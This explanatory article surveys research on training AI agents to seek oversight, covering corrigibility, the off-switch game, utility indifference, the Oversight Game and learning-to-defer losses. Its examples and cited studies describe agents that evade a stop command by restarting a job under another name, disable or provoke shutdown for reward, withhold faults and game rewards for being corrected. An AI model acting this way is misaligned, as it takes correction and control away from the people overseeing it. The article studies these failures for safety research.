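# Training AI agents to seek oversight

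## What it means for an agent to seek oversight

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages, and chooses each action based on the result of the last. Most agents today run on a large language model. Oversight means that people check what an agent does and can correct, stop or redirect it. AI safety researchers have long asked whether an agent will tolerate oversight. A narrower body of work examines whether an agent will seek it, which means bringing a decision, a doubt or a fault to a person without being asked.

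Suppose a company tells an agent to clean up its customer database by merging duplicate records and deleting accounts that nobody has used for three years. Partway through, the agent reaches a batch of 4,000 unused accounts, 310 of which have unpaid invoices. Deleting an account also deletes its invoices, and last night's backup failed.

Suppose a clean-up job involves deleting 310 accounts that contain invoices, and the backup has failed. One agent starts deleting, and when an administrator sends a stop command, it restarts the job under another name because an unfinished clean-up counts as a failure. A second agent also starts deleting but stops when told to, so whatever it has not yet deleted survives. A third agent seeks oversight before deleting anything. It tells the administrator about the invoices and the failed backup, and asks whether to delete, archive or skip the accounts. If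 the administrator is at lunch and sends no stop command, the second agent destroys as many invoices as the first.

These agents differ in their policies. A policy is the rule, usually learned, that maps what an agent observes to what it does. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries things, the training procedure scores the results with a number called the reward, and the policy shifts towards whatever scored well. If the reward counts only cleaned records, every pause to ask a question lowers the reward. An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its actual success rate, so that it is right 70% of the time when it states 70% confidence. A poorly calibrated agent will ask at the wrong moments even if its training rewards asking, because it cannot tell which of its decisions are unreliable.

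### Four kinds of request and two kinds of error

An agent makes a request when it asks a person for clarification, permission, review or a decision. The reviewer is the person who answers the request. The reviewer has to provide something different for each of the four kinds of request.

An agent requests clarification to find out what a person meant. For example, an "unused" account might be one with no logins or one with no purchases. The LessWrong reference entry *Corrigibility* (2025) describes the same problem in image recognition. Engineers train a classifier to spot tanks, but every tank photograph in the training set is darker than the rest, so "tank" and "low light" fit the data equally well. The entry recommends that the system ask which one the engineers meant instead of settling on a mixture of the two.

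An agent requests permission when the meaning is clear but the step needs someone's authority, as with the invoices. When it requests review, it asks a person to check finished work before others rely on it. When it discloses a fault, it tells a person that something has gone wrong, perhaps through its own actions, and leaves the person to decide what happens next. For example, it might report that yesterday's merge joined two different customers who share a name. Disclosure conflicts most with reward, because it lowers the score of work that might otherwise have passed.

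Whatever its kind, a request can be right or wrong in its timing.

| | The decision needed a person | The decision did not need a person |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent asked** | Useful request: it asks about the accounts with unpaid invoices | Needless request: it asks whether to merge two identical records |
| **The agent did not ask** | Missed request: it deletes the invoices | Warranted silence: it merges the identical records |

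A decision "needs a person" here when an answer would improve the outcome enough to justify the interruption. The table is therefore harder to fill in than it looks, because someone has to estimate both the improvement and the burden of interrupting. This definition also makes simple accuracy a bad score. If ten of a job's 1,000 steps need a person, an agent that never asks gets 99% of its ask-or-act choices right but misses all ten, while an agent that always asks catches all ten but sends 990 needless requests.

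The two errors also differ in how easily people notice them. A needless request annoys the person who receives it, while a missed request goes unnoticed until someone discovers the damage, which may be months later or never. Training that relies on users' complaints will therefore tend to discourage an agent from asking, whether or not it should ask.

### Tolerating correction and assisting it

The distinction between accepting correction and helping with it goes back to *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which set out the concept for AI research. Their main worry was that agents would resist correction. An agent that maximises some goal will usually achieve less of it if people switch the agent off or rewrite the goal, so it has a reason to prevent both. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention despite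 having this reason to resist.

Their definition requires more than non-resistance, though. A corrigible agent must "at least tolerate and preferably assist" its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it must not manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair broken safety measures or at least notify the programmers, and such a notification is a disclosure of a fault in the sense used above. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, including when it builds other agents.

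The "preferably" half gets much less attention in the paper's mathematics. Soares and colleagues narrow the problem to a shutdown button and list five conditions. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button. It should have no incentive to prevent the press, and also none to cause it, because a badly set reward can make an agent provoke its own correction. It should build only successors that also obey the button, and it should otherwise pursue its ordinary goal. None of these conditions requires the agent to report anything to anyone. Soares and colleagues found no design that met all five.

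*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) restates the same five conditions and gives a formal solution. In its basic setting, the agent can act, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. The design ranks deference above every other objective, including truthfulness and task performance. Nayebi proves that, under this ranking, the best policy is to wait for approval whenever waiting is an option. An agent that followed this policy literally would ask before merging each pair of duplicate records. It would meet the formal standard for corrigibility but would not distinguish useful requests from needless ones.

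The LessWrong entry calls active assistance a stronger form of corrigibility and leaves it out of the primary specification, because people might prefer an AI to be passive about its own shutdown. That preference is reasonable, since an agent that helps with its own correction needs some view of what the correction should be and may steer people towards it. The concern seems overdone for the invoices, where the agent can report a fact and leave the decision to people. It is more serious when the agent has hundreds of facts and chooses which to report.

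### Christiano's broad notion and Harms's single goal

Paul Christiano's essay *Corrigibility* (2017) treats respecting an off switch as one small part of corrigibility, which mainly consists of helping people. A corrigible AI helps them work out whether they built the right AI and fix their mistakes. It also keeps them informed, spares them unpleasant surprises, helps them clarify their preferences, and leaves them in effective control of their resources.

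Christiano expects much of an agent's oversight-seeking to follow from acting on its overseer's short-term preferences, because those include a preference for being able to correct the agent. Such an agent turns off when the overseer presses the off button simply because the overseer wants it off. It doesn't need a deep model of human values to predict this, or to predict that people object to lies.

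That is plausible for off switches and lies, though less so for the timing of requests. Everyone wants to avoid unpleasant surprises, but it is much harder to predict which of two hundred small doubts an administrator wants to hear about on a Friday afternoon, and the answer varies by administrator.

Max Harms (2024), in *0. CAST*, disputes the claim that corrigibility will emerge from training an agent to satisfy people's immediate preferences. Suppose the agent has learned those preferences slightly wrong and gives happiness too much weight. If it reports the flaw, people will correct it, and the corrected version will serve them worse by the agent's own faulty measure. An agent that discloses faults only because people like disclosure therefore has a reason not to disclose this one. Christiano accepts a version of this point. He says that when an agent is corrigible only as a means to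 long-term values it supposedly shares with its overseer, a slight divergence in those values can turn the two into adversaries.

Harms proposes making corrigibility the agent's only top-level goal, an approach called Corrigibility as Singular Target (CAST). Everything else the agent does, from writing code to answering customers politely, would come from instructions that people can change. Harms considers it dangerous to combine corrigibility with other top-level goals, because the agent may defend those goals against correction.

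*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) describes an agent that cautiously reflects on itself as "a flawed tool" and concentrates on empowering its principal to fix its flaws and mistakes. The principal is the person or group with the right to direct and correct the agent. Besides deferring to the principal, the agent seeks oversight in two ways. It "beeps" for advice before irreversible or ambiguous decisions, and it volunteers its uncertainties and possible flaws. In a hypothetical example, a model told to maximise a company's profits first asks over what period, by what methods, and whether it should flag harmful side effects.

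One of their training stories is more useful for deciding when to involve the principal. An agent finds a refrigerator door open. Leaving it open may spoil the food, which can't be undone, whereas anyone can reopen a closed door. So the agent closes the door and then tells the principal, in case there was an urgent reason to have it open. Acting reversibly and reporting afterwards is far less disruptive for the principal than a question that holds up the work. In the database case, the agent could archive the 310 accounts, tell the principal, and carry on.

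Potham and Harms present a research agenda that proposes experiments on models with 7 billion to over 70 billion parameters and reports no results. Their stories illustrate what the behaviour would look like but are not evidence that training can produce it.

### Would a nearly corrigible agent help finish the job?

The strongest attraction of CAST, if it holds, is that developers would not need to get corrigibility exactly right. Most goals give an agent a reason to resist having them changed. An agent built to make paperclips will resist a change that makes it care about staples, because it would then make fewer paperclips. Harms argues that corrigibility is nearly unique among useful goals in not giving an agent this reason, so an almost-corrigible agent should "assist, rather than resist" its developers in making it more corrigible. Each round of correction would make the next one easier.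 Christiano had made a similar argument, comparing corrigibility to a broad basin that draws nearby systems in. He argued that even an agent with only a rough idea of its overseer's preferences can work out that the overseer would like that idea to improve.

Harms also names an opposing force, which is that learning to be competent involves learning to protect oneself from interference, the reverse of what corrigibility requires. Harms did not claim to know which force would be stronger. The case for the basin picture has since weakened. Jeremy Gillen (2025) criticized it as "a misleading gloss", and Harms added notes to *0. CAST* conceding a critical flaw in the metaphor and reporting that an attempt to define corrigibility mathematically had "failed catastrophically". The metaphor conflates how close an agent's behavior is to corrigible with how much its developers would have to change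 to make it reliably so. An agent may behave almost corrigibly and still need more than small adjustments.

Even the hopeful version of the argument depends on the "assist" half of the definition. Developers can only correct the flaws they know about, so an almost-corrigible agent that accepts every edit but never mentions a flaw its developers have overlooked will keep that flaw.

### Whose correction, and what counts as one

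The administrator gave the database agent its task, but the invoices belong to the finance department, and a stranger with a stolen password can send a stop command as easily as either. If an agent defers to its principal, how well it behaves depends on how good the principal is and how reliably the agent can recognise them. Harms accepts that corrigible AI is "extremely vulnerable to misuse". Harms's later *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) suggests that the principal of a very powerful system could be a team of many people, chosen for trustworthiness and perhaps acting only by consensus, but adds that such arrangements may not work. Each request would also take up more people's time, since the whole team would have to consider it.

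A harder objection is that it is unclear what makes a correction legitimate. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, points out that human goals are under-determined and open to manipulation, and that nobody has found a principled line between changing someone's goals by good counsel and changing them by manipulation. Requests for oversight raise this problem because every request influences the person who answers it. "May I delete 4,000 accounts that are past the retention limit?" and "May I delete 310 unpaid invoices?" can both truthfully describe the same step, but they will probably get different answers. An agent that writes to its reviewer several times a day has more chances to shape the reviewer's judgement than one that only waits for correction.

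### Why tolerance may not be enough

The argument for seeking oversight despite this risk is that a reviewer cannot correct a problem nobody points out. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to people are logically independent, so an agent can satisfy the shutdown conditions in the basic setting and still leave people worse off on average. To guarantee benefit, the proof assumes a vigilant overseer who always stops the agent when letting it act has a lower expected value than switching it off. But the overseer estimates those values from what they can observe and what the agent has told them. An administrator who sees only "delete 4,000 unused accounts" may approve the step after careful, correct reasoning and still lose the invoices.

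Human reviewers pay less attention as requests pile up, so an agent has to choose what to send them. Two questions remain open. The first is whether training can teach an agent when to ask, so that it brings invoices to a person, for example, but merges identical records by itself. The second is whether training can do this without also teaching the agent to game whatever rewards good timing. The agent might ask questions that only make it look careful, word requests to win approval, or stay silent about faults that nobody is likely to find.

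## When an agent has reason to want a check

An agent trained by reinforcement learning will learn to ask for a check only if asking increases its reward. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the simplest model of when it does. The result is encouraging, but it depends on what the agent knows, what the person knows, and how the designer has written the reward.

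### The off-switch game

The game has two players, a robot and a person. The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the person, where U is positive if the action helps and negative if it does harm. Only the person knows U. The robot's objective is to maximize the value to the person, and it moves first. It can act immediately, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

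Acting at once is worth E[U], the average of U over everything the robot considers possible, and not acting is worth 0. Without the person, the robot can therefore get at most max(E[U], 0). If it waits, a rational person will allow the action when U is positive and stop it when U is negative, so the result is max(U, 0), which averages E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never smaller than U or 0, its average is never smaller than E[U] or 0. Waiting is therefore never worse than the robot's best choice on its own, and it is better whenever the robot thinks the action might help but might also do harm.

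Suppose an agent is deciding whether to delete the 310 accounts with unpaid invoices. It believes there is a 70% chance that the finance department keeps its own copies, which would make deletion worth +10, and a 30% chance that it does not, which would make deletion worth -20. Acting alone is worth 0.7 × 10 - 0.3 × 20 = 1, so an agent that looked only at the average would delete the accounts. The administrator knows whether finance has copies and would allow the deletion only if it does, so deferring is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The difference of 6 is the expected damage that the administrator prevents.

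Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never has negative expected value. The information is free here because waiting doesn't reduce the payoff in this game. For the same reason, the game doesn't penalize needless requests, so an agent that is sure two records are identical neither gains nor loses by asking about them. If interruptions did reduce the payoff, the agent should ask about the invoices only if interrupting the administrator reduced it by less than 6.

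### People who make mistakes

Administrators sometimes misread messages or approve things they should have stopped. Suppose the administrator gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever answer is right. An agent that defers now gets the +10 only when the administrator correctly approves, and the -20 when they wrongly approve. The expected value of deferring is 0.7 × 10 × (1 - e) - 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 - 13e. Acting alone has an expected value of 1, so deferring is better as long as e is below 6/13, or about 46%, which is only slightly more accurate than a coin flip.

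The reviewer error rate an agent should tolerate depends on how unsure the agent is. If it were 95% sure that finance had copies, acting alone would be worth 8.5 and deferring 9.5 - 10.5e, so asking would be better only if the error rate were below about 9.5%. Consulting a reviewer who is wrong one time in ten would then be slightly worse than acting alone, although the same reviewer is well worth consulting in the first case. How often real reviewers err is an empirical question.

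People also tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a person who allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(-U/β)), where a larger β means more random choices. At β = 10, the administrator would wrongly block the harmless deletion about 27% of the time but wrongly approve the harmful one only about 12% of the time, and deferring would be worth about 4.4. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the best alternative comes to

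σ² × E[π′(U)] - |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π′(U) measures how steeply the person's chance of approving rises as the action gets better, and Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules what the robot would have done alone. The robot has more reason to wait when it is less sure of U and when the person's answers depend more on U. If the answers have nothing to do with U, the positive term is zero and the robot only loses by asking. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

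Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that the game's value peaks when the robot's uncertainty matches what its evidence warrants. Extra doubt makes the robot more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss grows faster when it has more actions to choose from. A designer therefore can't simply make the agent very unsure of everything, because the incentive to ask depends on good calibration and on the agent reporting its confidence honestly.

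### Certainty and wrong models

An agent that is completely certain of U has nothing to learn from the person. It prefers not to ask if there is any chance the person will make a mistake, and is indifferent if the person always decides correctly. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a robot that estimates the person's preferences from what they communicate. If the person is boundedly rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

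The proof also assumes that the person knows U. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) proves that when the person and the AI each see only part of the situation, the AI may have reason to disable its switch even if the person is perfectly rational. An administrator who has not heard about the failed backup, for example, sees only part of the situation.

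Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, raised the more serious objection that the agent's model of human preferences may be wrong. In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the off-switch game, a machine learns what a person values by observing them. In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 - 52θ, where θ is either 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. The risky action is worth either 2 or -50. In one case in ten, a programmer has made a sign error and the agent uses 2 + 52θ instead.

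An agent with the error values the risky action at either 2 or 54, depending on θ. The person can order it to take the safe action, or later to shut down, but the order can only change the agent's belief about θ, and the agent rates the risky action higher for both values. The agent is uncertain about θ but not about the thing it has wrong. In 5% of games, the agent has the error and θ = 1, giving a payoff of -50 and contributing -2.5 to the expected value. Since no other outcome earns more than 2, the game's expected value is negative whatever the person does. The off-switch theorem does not apply because it assumes that the agent's beliefs follow correctly from a correct model.

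Carey concludes that a shutdown command should not depend on the agent working out that it ought to obey. In the same example, hard-coding obedience restores a positive expected value of 0.9, but this fails if the agent can find a route that avoids the point where it would receive the command. Carey suggests a small shutdown module, simple enough for people to verify its code, attached to an agent that has no incentive to remove or avoid it.

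Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the off-switch paper, answered this kind of objection in an exchange published in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). He said that a designer should never give an agent a starting belief that rules out the truth, and that an agent that begins with weak beliefs and still expects to learn more will act cautiously, observe and ask permission. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the 2015 *Corrigibility* paper, responded that such an agent stops asking once it expects no further useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain or right. He added that the agent can also foresee that moment and protect itself from shutdown before then, planning to get the remaining information and then act on its own conclusions.

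The two sides disagree about whether an agent could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that no evidence would correct. Later work suggests that the conditions for safety are demanding. Carey and Everitt (2023) prove in *Human Control* that a CIRL agent follows shutdown requests if, among other things, it knows everything the person observes and the person never requests an unneeded shutdown. Carey also seems right that no machine can reason over every possible set of human values, so designers will have to take shortcuts.

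The off-switch argument gives an agent cleaning up a database a reason to ask only about doubts it already has, such as whether the finance team keeps copies. People most need some other way to intervene when the agent makes an error it doesn't suspect.

### Why paying for corrections backfires

If an agent's own doubts are unreliable, a designer might want to reward it directly for accepting correction. Soares and colleagues showed why this is difficult. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for finishing its task and 4 for shutting down when someone presses a button. A press would lower its reward by 6, so it will prevent one if doing so takes away less than that. If the designer raises the shutdown reward to 15, the agent gets 5 more from a press than from finishing the task. It then has a reason to get the button pressed, and if it cannot reach the button, it may do something harmful so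 that people press it.

Rewarding an agent for each correction it receives creates the same problem. If the database agent earned 3 points whenever the administrator overruled a proposal, it could earn points by proposing to delete invoices it already knew the administrator wanted to keep. The request would seem conscientious, and the administrator would feel that the correction had been useful. An agent in the off-switch game has no such incentive, because the value of a correction there is only the harm it prevents.

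An obvious fix is to make the two rewards equal. That works when the designer knows in advance what finishing the job is worth, but the figure changes as the agent learns and acts. Soares and colleagues therefore examined "utility indifference", which adjusts the shutdown reward so that the agent always expects the same reward whether or not the button is pressed. They found a flaw, which a coin toss illustrates. The agent gets 10 for heads and nothing for tails, so if it only watches, it expects 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected reward without a press is 10. The adjustment gives the agent 10 after a press as well, so building the arm appears to double its expected reward, and the agent has an incentive to trigger its own shutdown whenever the news is bad.

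Carey's paper describes another failure. If the reward for shutting down is large enough, even an agent with a correct model of its task shuts down at the first opportunity and does no work.

*Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) argues that designers can overcome the danger of provoked shutdowns, even for agents that have shutdown as their goal. Training may also fail to teach agents to provoke shutdown. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, trained agents to cross a grid in which one tile usually sent a shutdown request. Some agents got 128 points for accepting shutdown and 32 for reaching the target, so their best plan was to keep returning to the tile until it sent a request. None of them learned to do this, and most continued to refuse shutdown.

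Results from a second grid partly supported the worry. Agents collected fruit, and picking supervised unripe fruit usually triggered an update to their goal. Agents given a large reward for accepting updates often left a ripe fruit beside them to look for a supervised one, although they did not learn to seek supervised fruit at every opportunity. Whether an agent exploits a reward for correction therefore depends on how thoroughly it has searched for ways to earn it, and longer training or greater capability makes that search more thorough.

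### The Oversight Game

The off-switch game covers a single decision. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, extend it to a long task in which asking has a cost and both sides learn from experience. They start with an agent whose training is finished and add a layer that decides only when to involve a person. At each step:

1. The trained agent proposes an action.
2. The added layer chooses to *play*, meaning go ahead, or to *ask*.
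3. At the same moment, without seeing that choice, the person chooses to *trust* or to *oversee*.
4. Their two choices determine what happens, both receive their rewards, and the task moves on.

| | The person trusts | The person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent plays** | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
| **The agent asks** | The proposed action goes ahead | The person keeps the action, replaces it or shuts the agent down |

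If the agent plays, meaning it acts without asking, a person who chooses to oversee it cannot intervene. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent settings where forcing an intervention is impractical or impossible, so safety depends on the agent's willingness to ask.

The main theorem concerns a *Markov potential game*. A Markov game has many steps, and at each step the players' choices determine both their rewards and the next situation. It is a potential game if, whenever one player alone changes policy, that player's expected long-run reward changes by exactly as much as a shared quantity called the potential. Each player's expected long-run reward therefore equals the potential plus a term that depends only on the other player's policy.

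According to the theorem, if switching from asking to playing in some situation benefits the agent, it cannot hurt the person. Suppose the switch raises the agent's long-run reward by 3. The person has not changed policy, so the agent's remainder stays the same and the potential must have risen by 3. The person's reward therefore rises by 3, plus any change in the person's own remainder. Under what Overman and Bayati call the ask-burden assumption, this remainder does not fall when the agent stops asking, so the person gains at least 3.

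The ask-burden assumption matters more than its name suggests, because it requires that acting alone never harms the person in a way the potential misses. Without it, the designer of a single-step version of the game could leave the loss of the invoices out of the potential and put it entirely in the administrator's remainder. The game would still be a potential game, but the agent could gain by deleting the invoices without asking. Overman and Bayati present the assumption as a condition for designers to meet, and proving the theorem does not show that a particular design meets it.

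The simplest way to meet the theorem's condition is to give the agent and the person the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. The theorem then becomes almost trivial, since anything that benefits one benefits the other. If any pair of policies for the agent and the person is safe, then some pair is safe with as little oversight as possible, and neither side alone can reduce asking or overseeing further without making the task unsafe. All of this depends on the designer's list of unsafe actions being right.

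Small differences between the agent's and the person's rewards weaken the guarantee considerably. If each reward can differ from a shared one by up to κ per step, the person can lose up to 4κ/(1 - γ) when the agent stops asking, where the discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.1, the bound is 40.

#### A corrector who knows only where the lava is

Overman and Bayati tested the game on a 10-by-12 grid. They trained an agent to reach a goal along dirt paths, then froze its policy and put lava across the paths in three places. Left alone, the agent walked through all three. The simulated person could recognise lava but did not know where the goal was, and corrected the agent by picking at random among the moves that did not enter lava. The penalty was 50 points for entering lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing.

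The agent and the reviewer both learned by trial and error from the shared reward. Lava violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and the agent still reached its goal. Both began by intervening about half the time and ended at 28.2%. The agent also learned to ask before it was next to the lava, at a point where its usual route would later lead there. So a reviewer who knows less about the task than the agent can still make it safer, provided the reviewer recognises danger and the agent asks in the right places.

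The experiment gives much less evidence about how an agent would handle unfamiliar people and new hazards. The agent and the simulated person practised on the map they were tested on, and they learned where to ask by running into lava. An agent that handles real invoices cannot learn by deleting them. The simulated person also never missed lava, grew tired or misunderstood a request. In the plain-language summary of *The Oversight Game* for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, Overman and Bayati warn that people who get too many requests stop giving useful answers. Their model leaves this out, because it applies the same small penalty to every request and the answers don't get worse as requests increase.

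A second experiment used office-like tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock when the user has not said for how long. Overman and Bayati trained on 114 scenarios and tested on 30 others. The agent asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones, which is close to the desired pattern. However, a language model played the human overseer, and Overman and Bayati had assigned the risks and penalties that both models learned from. They leave tests with human overseers to future work.

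#### What the agent knows and the person does not

The Oversight Game assumes that both players have full information. Tong (2026) drops that assumption in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* and finds a case in which a well-meaning agent keeps quiet about a danger. A warehouse robot is about to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and the load will probably fall. The floor operator cannot see this and puts the chance of such a hazard at 30%. The grab is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and -840 if it is not, so the operator expects it to be worth 0.7 × 430 - 0.3 × 840 = 49.

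Since 49 is positive, the operator would approve the grab if asked. The robot can predict this, and asking would reduce the payoff by 100, so it does not ask and the shelf falls. The robot and the operator want the same outcome, and the operator's decision is reasonable given what the operator knows.

The problem goes away if the operator treats a request as evidence. If the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, and the operator knows this, a request is reason enough to stop the grab. Tong calculates that this arrangement beats never asking by 96 points on average, even with only an even chance that the operator is the kind who would want to stop. It works only if the robot doesn't ask about sound shelves. If it asked before every grab, a request would give the operator no new information, so the operator would still estimate the risk at 30% and approve every grab. Needless requests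 therefore waste the operator's time and make useful requests less informative.

An agent that writes in plain language could report the broken bracket, which Tong's robot cannot do within a single round. But the operator would still have to decide whether to believe the report, and that would depend on how accurate earlier reports had been.

### Goals that accept correction without asking for it

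Hudson's proposal, also presented at ICML 2026, addresses the agent's resistance to being changed. The *corrigibility transformation* converts almost any goal into a version under which the agent accepts updates, including shutdown, sent through channels the designer has approved. The designer first lets the agent refuse any update without penalty, so it has no reason to put effort into blocking the channel. The designer then scores each action by the long-run reward it would bring if the agent refused all updates, and adds a small bonus if the agent is willing to accept them. The agent is made to maximise only this immediate score.

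Suppose an agent scores 10 for heading straight to a target while refusing shutdown, 8 for taking a detour to disable the shutdown signal, and a bonus of 1 for being willing to accept shutdown. Going straight while accepting shutdown scores 11, more than any other option. The agent's score doesn't fall if a shutdown then comes. The agent also gains nothing by provoking a shutdown, because it earns the bonus for being willing to accept one, whether or not it comes. A bonus for each correction would instead give the agent a reason to provoke corrections.

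In Hudson's shutdown grid, where the approved signal came 90% of the time, agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89% of runs under one condition and 92% under another. No other training method exceeded 10%. In a separate test, Hudson described such a goal to language models in their instructions, without training them on it, and they made far fewer attempts to escape a monitor. Training language models on the transformed goal might instil the behaviour more firmly, but Hudson has not yet tested this.

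The transformation doesn't change the agent's ordinary choices, so an agent whose original goal gave it no reason to ask for a check still has none. Hudson acknowledges that an agent can do serious damage before anyone requests an update, and suggests that designers include a duty to keep people informed in the original goal. A database agent whose original goal counts only cleaned records would still delete the 310 accounts unless someone stopped it in time.

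## Learning which decisions to hand to a person

An agent with a reason to ask still has to work out which decisions to ask about. In 1970, C. K. Chow analysed a simple version of this problem: when a classifier, a program that sorts each input into one of several classes, should decline to answer. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and a fixed amount c for declining. If the classifier gives its most likely class a probability p, answering has an expected penalty of 1 - p, so it should decline whenever p is below 1 - c. At c = 0.2, it answers only when it is at least 80% sure.

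Chow's rule depends on good calibration, but even a perfectly calibrated classifier that follows it can send the wrong cases to a person. The penalty c for deferring is the same for every input, so the rule doesn't account for how well the person would do on each one.

Suppose the database agent is labeling accounts as live or abandoned and is 60% sure that each of two accounts is abandoned. One belongs to a local customer the administrator knows, and the administrator would label it correctly 95% of the time. The other came with a company the firm bought last year. The administrator has never dealt with it and would be right half the time.

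| | Agent's best guess is right | Administrator is right | Chow's rule, c = 0.2 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Local customer** | 60% | 95% | Ask | Ask |
| **Acquired customer** | 60% | 50% | Ask | Act alone |

Asking about both accounts gives 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 expected errors. If c is above 0.4, the agent labels both itself, which gives 0.8 expected errors. Asking only about the local customer would give 0.05 + 0.4 = 0.45, but no value of c produces that choice, because the agent is equally unsure about both accounts.

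### Comparing the model with the expert

Learning to defer replaces the fixed cost with a comparison. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier h together with a rejector r, which decides for each input whether the classifier or an expert answers. For an input x with right answer y and expert's answer m, the system loss is

L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ].

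Each 1{...} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The loss is therefore the error rate of the whole system, counting the classifier's mistakes on the inputs it keeps and the expert's mistakes on those the expert receives.

Someone who knew all the relevant probabilities could minimise this loss exactly. The result is the Bayes-optimal rule. It gives the most likely class as the answer, but defers when

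P(m = y | x) ≥ max over k of P(y = k | x),

that is, when the expert's chance of being right on this input is at least the model's best class probability. If consulting the expert also costs a fee, the rule subtracts the fee from the expert's side. For an expert who is never wrong and charges c, it becomes Chow's rule again.

The expert may know things the classifier can't observe. For example, the administrator might remember a phone call with the local customer. Training requires only the inputs, the right answers and the expert's past answers, not a record of what the expert knew.

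### Training with a substitute loss

Training improves a model by making many small changes to its parameters, each in a direction that lowers the loss. The system loss gives no such direction, because a tiny change to the parameters usually changes no answer or deferral. Designers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the system loss.

Mozannar and Sontag give the model one output for each class and one more for deferring. The outputs become probabilities that add up to 1, and the system takes whichever option has the highest. The surrogate loss for one training example is

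-log p(y) - 1{m = y} · log p(defer).

The term -log p(y) is the usual loss for training a classifier, and it falls as the model puts more probability on the right answer. The term with log p(defer) applies only if the expert answered correctly, and it falls as the model puts more probability on deferring. If the expert was wrong, putting probability on deferring only takes it away from the right answer, so the loss discourages deferring.

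A surrogate is consistent if minimising it over all possible functions, with unlimited data, leads to the same decisions as minimising the real loss. Mozannar and Sontag prove that their surrogate is consistent. At its minimum, each class gets its true probability divided by 1 + P(m = y | x), and deferring gets P(m = y | x) divided by the same amount. For the local customer, "abandoned" gets 0.6/1.95 = 0.31 and deferring gets 0.95/1.95 = 0.49, so the agent asks. For the acquired customer, "abandoned" gets 0.6/1.5 = 0.40 and deferring gets 0.5/1.5 = 0.33, so the agent acts alone.

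A more obvious method is to train the classifier by itself, train a second model to predict when the expert is right, and compare their confidence. This method is also consistent, but the classifier learns nothing about the expert, so a small classifier may use much of its capacity on cases the expert would have handled anyway.

Mozannar and Sontag compared the two methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a simulated expert who was perfect on five classes and guessed on the rest. With 2,000 training images, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy and the confidence method 62.3%. In another test, they simulated an average human annotator by sampling from labels that real people had given. Joint training reached 96.3%, against 95.1% for the confidence method and 95.2% for the simulated annotator alone, but it deferred on 48% of images, compared with 21% for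 the confidence method. The test did not penalize deferring, but a designer who had to pay for people's time might well prefer the slightly less accurate system.

Deferral can also change which groups the errors affect. On a hate-speech task, the classifier wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than other tweets, with a gap of 0.226 between the two rates. The simulated expert's gap was 0.03, but combining the classifier and expert with the confidence method raised the gap to 0.449. Joint training did not do significantly better.

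### Models that cannot fit everything

The consistency guarantee assumes that training can choose among all possible functions, but in practice it can choose only among those that a particular kind of model can represent. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) constructed cases in which a linear classifier and a linear rejector can together make no errors. The 2020 loss and every other earlier method they tried failed to find a good pair.

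The 2020 loss penalises the model for not knowing the answer even when it rightly defers. Suppose the expert is right about an input, and the model puts 0.9 on deferring and 0.05 on the right answer. The system handles this case correctly, but the loss is -log 0.05 - log 0.9, or about 3.1. It would be lower, at about 1.4, if the model split its probability evenly between deferring and the right answer. Training therefore pushes the model to learn cases it could leave to the expert. The replacement puts both options inside one logarithm:

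-2 log( p(y) + 1{m = y} · p(defer) ).

In the same case, this loss is about 0.1. When the expert is right, the loss is the same whether the model learns the answer or defers.

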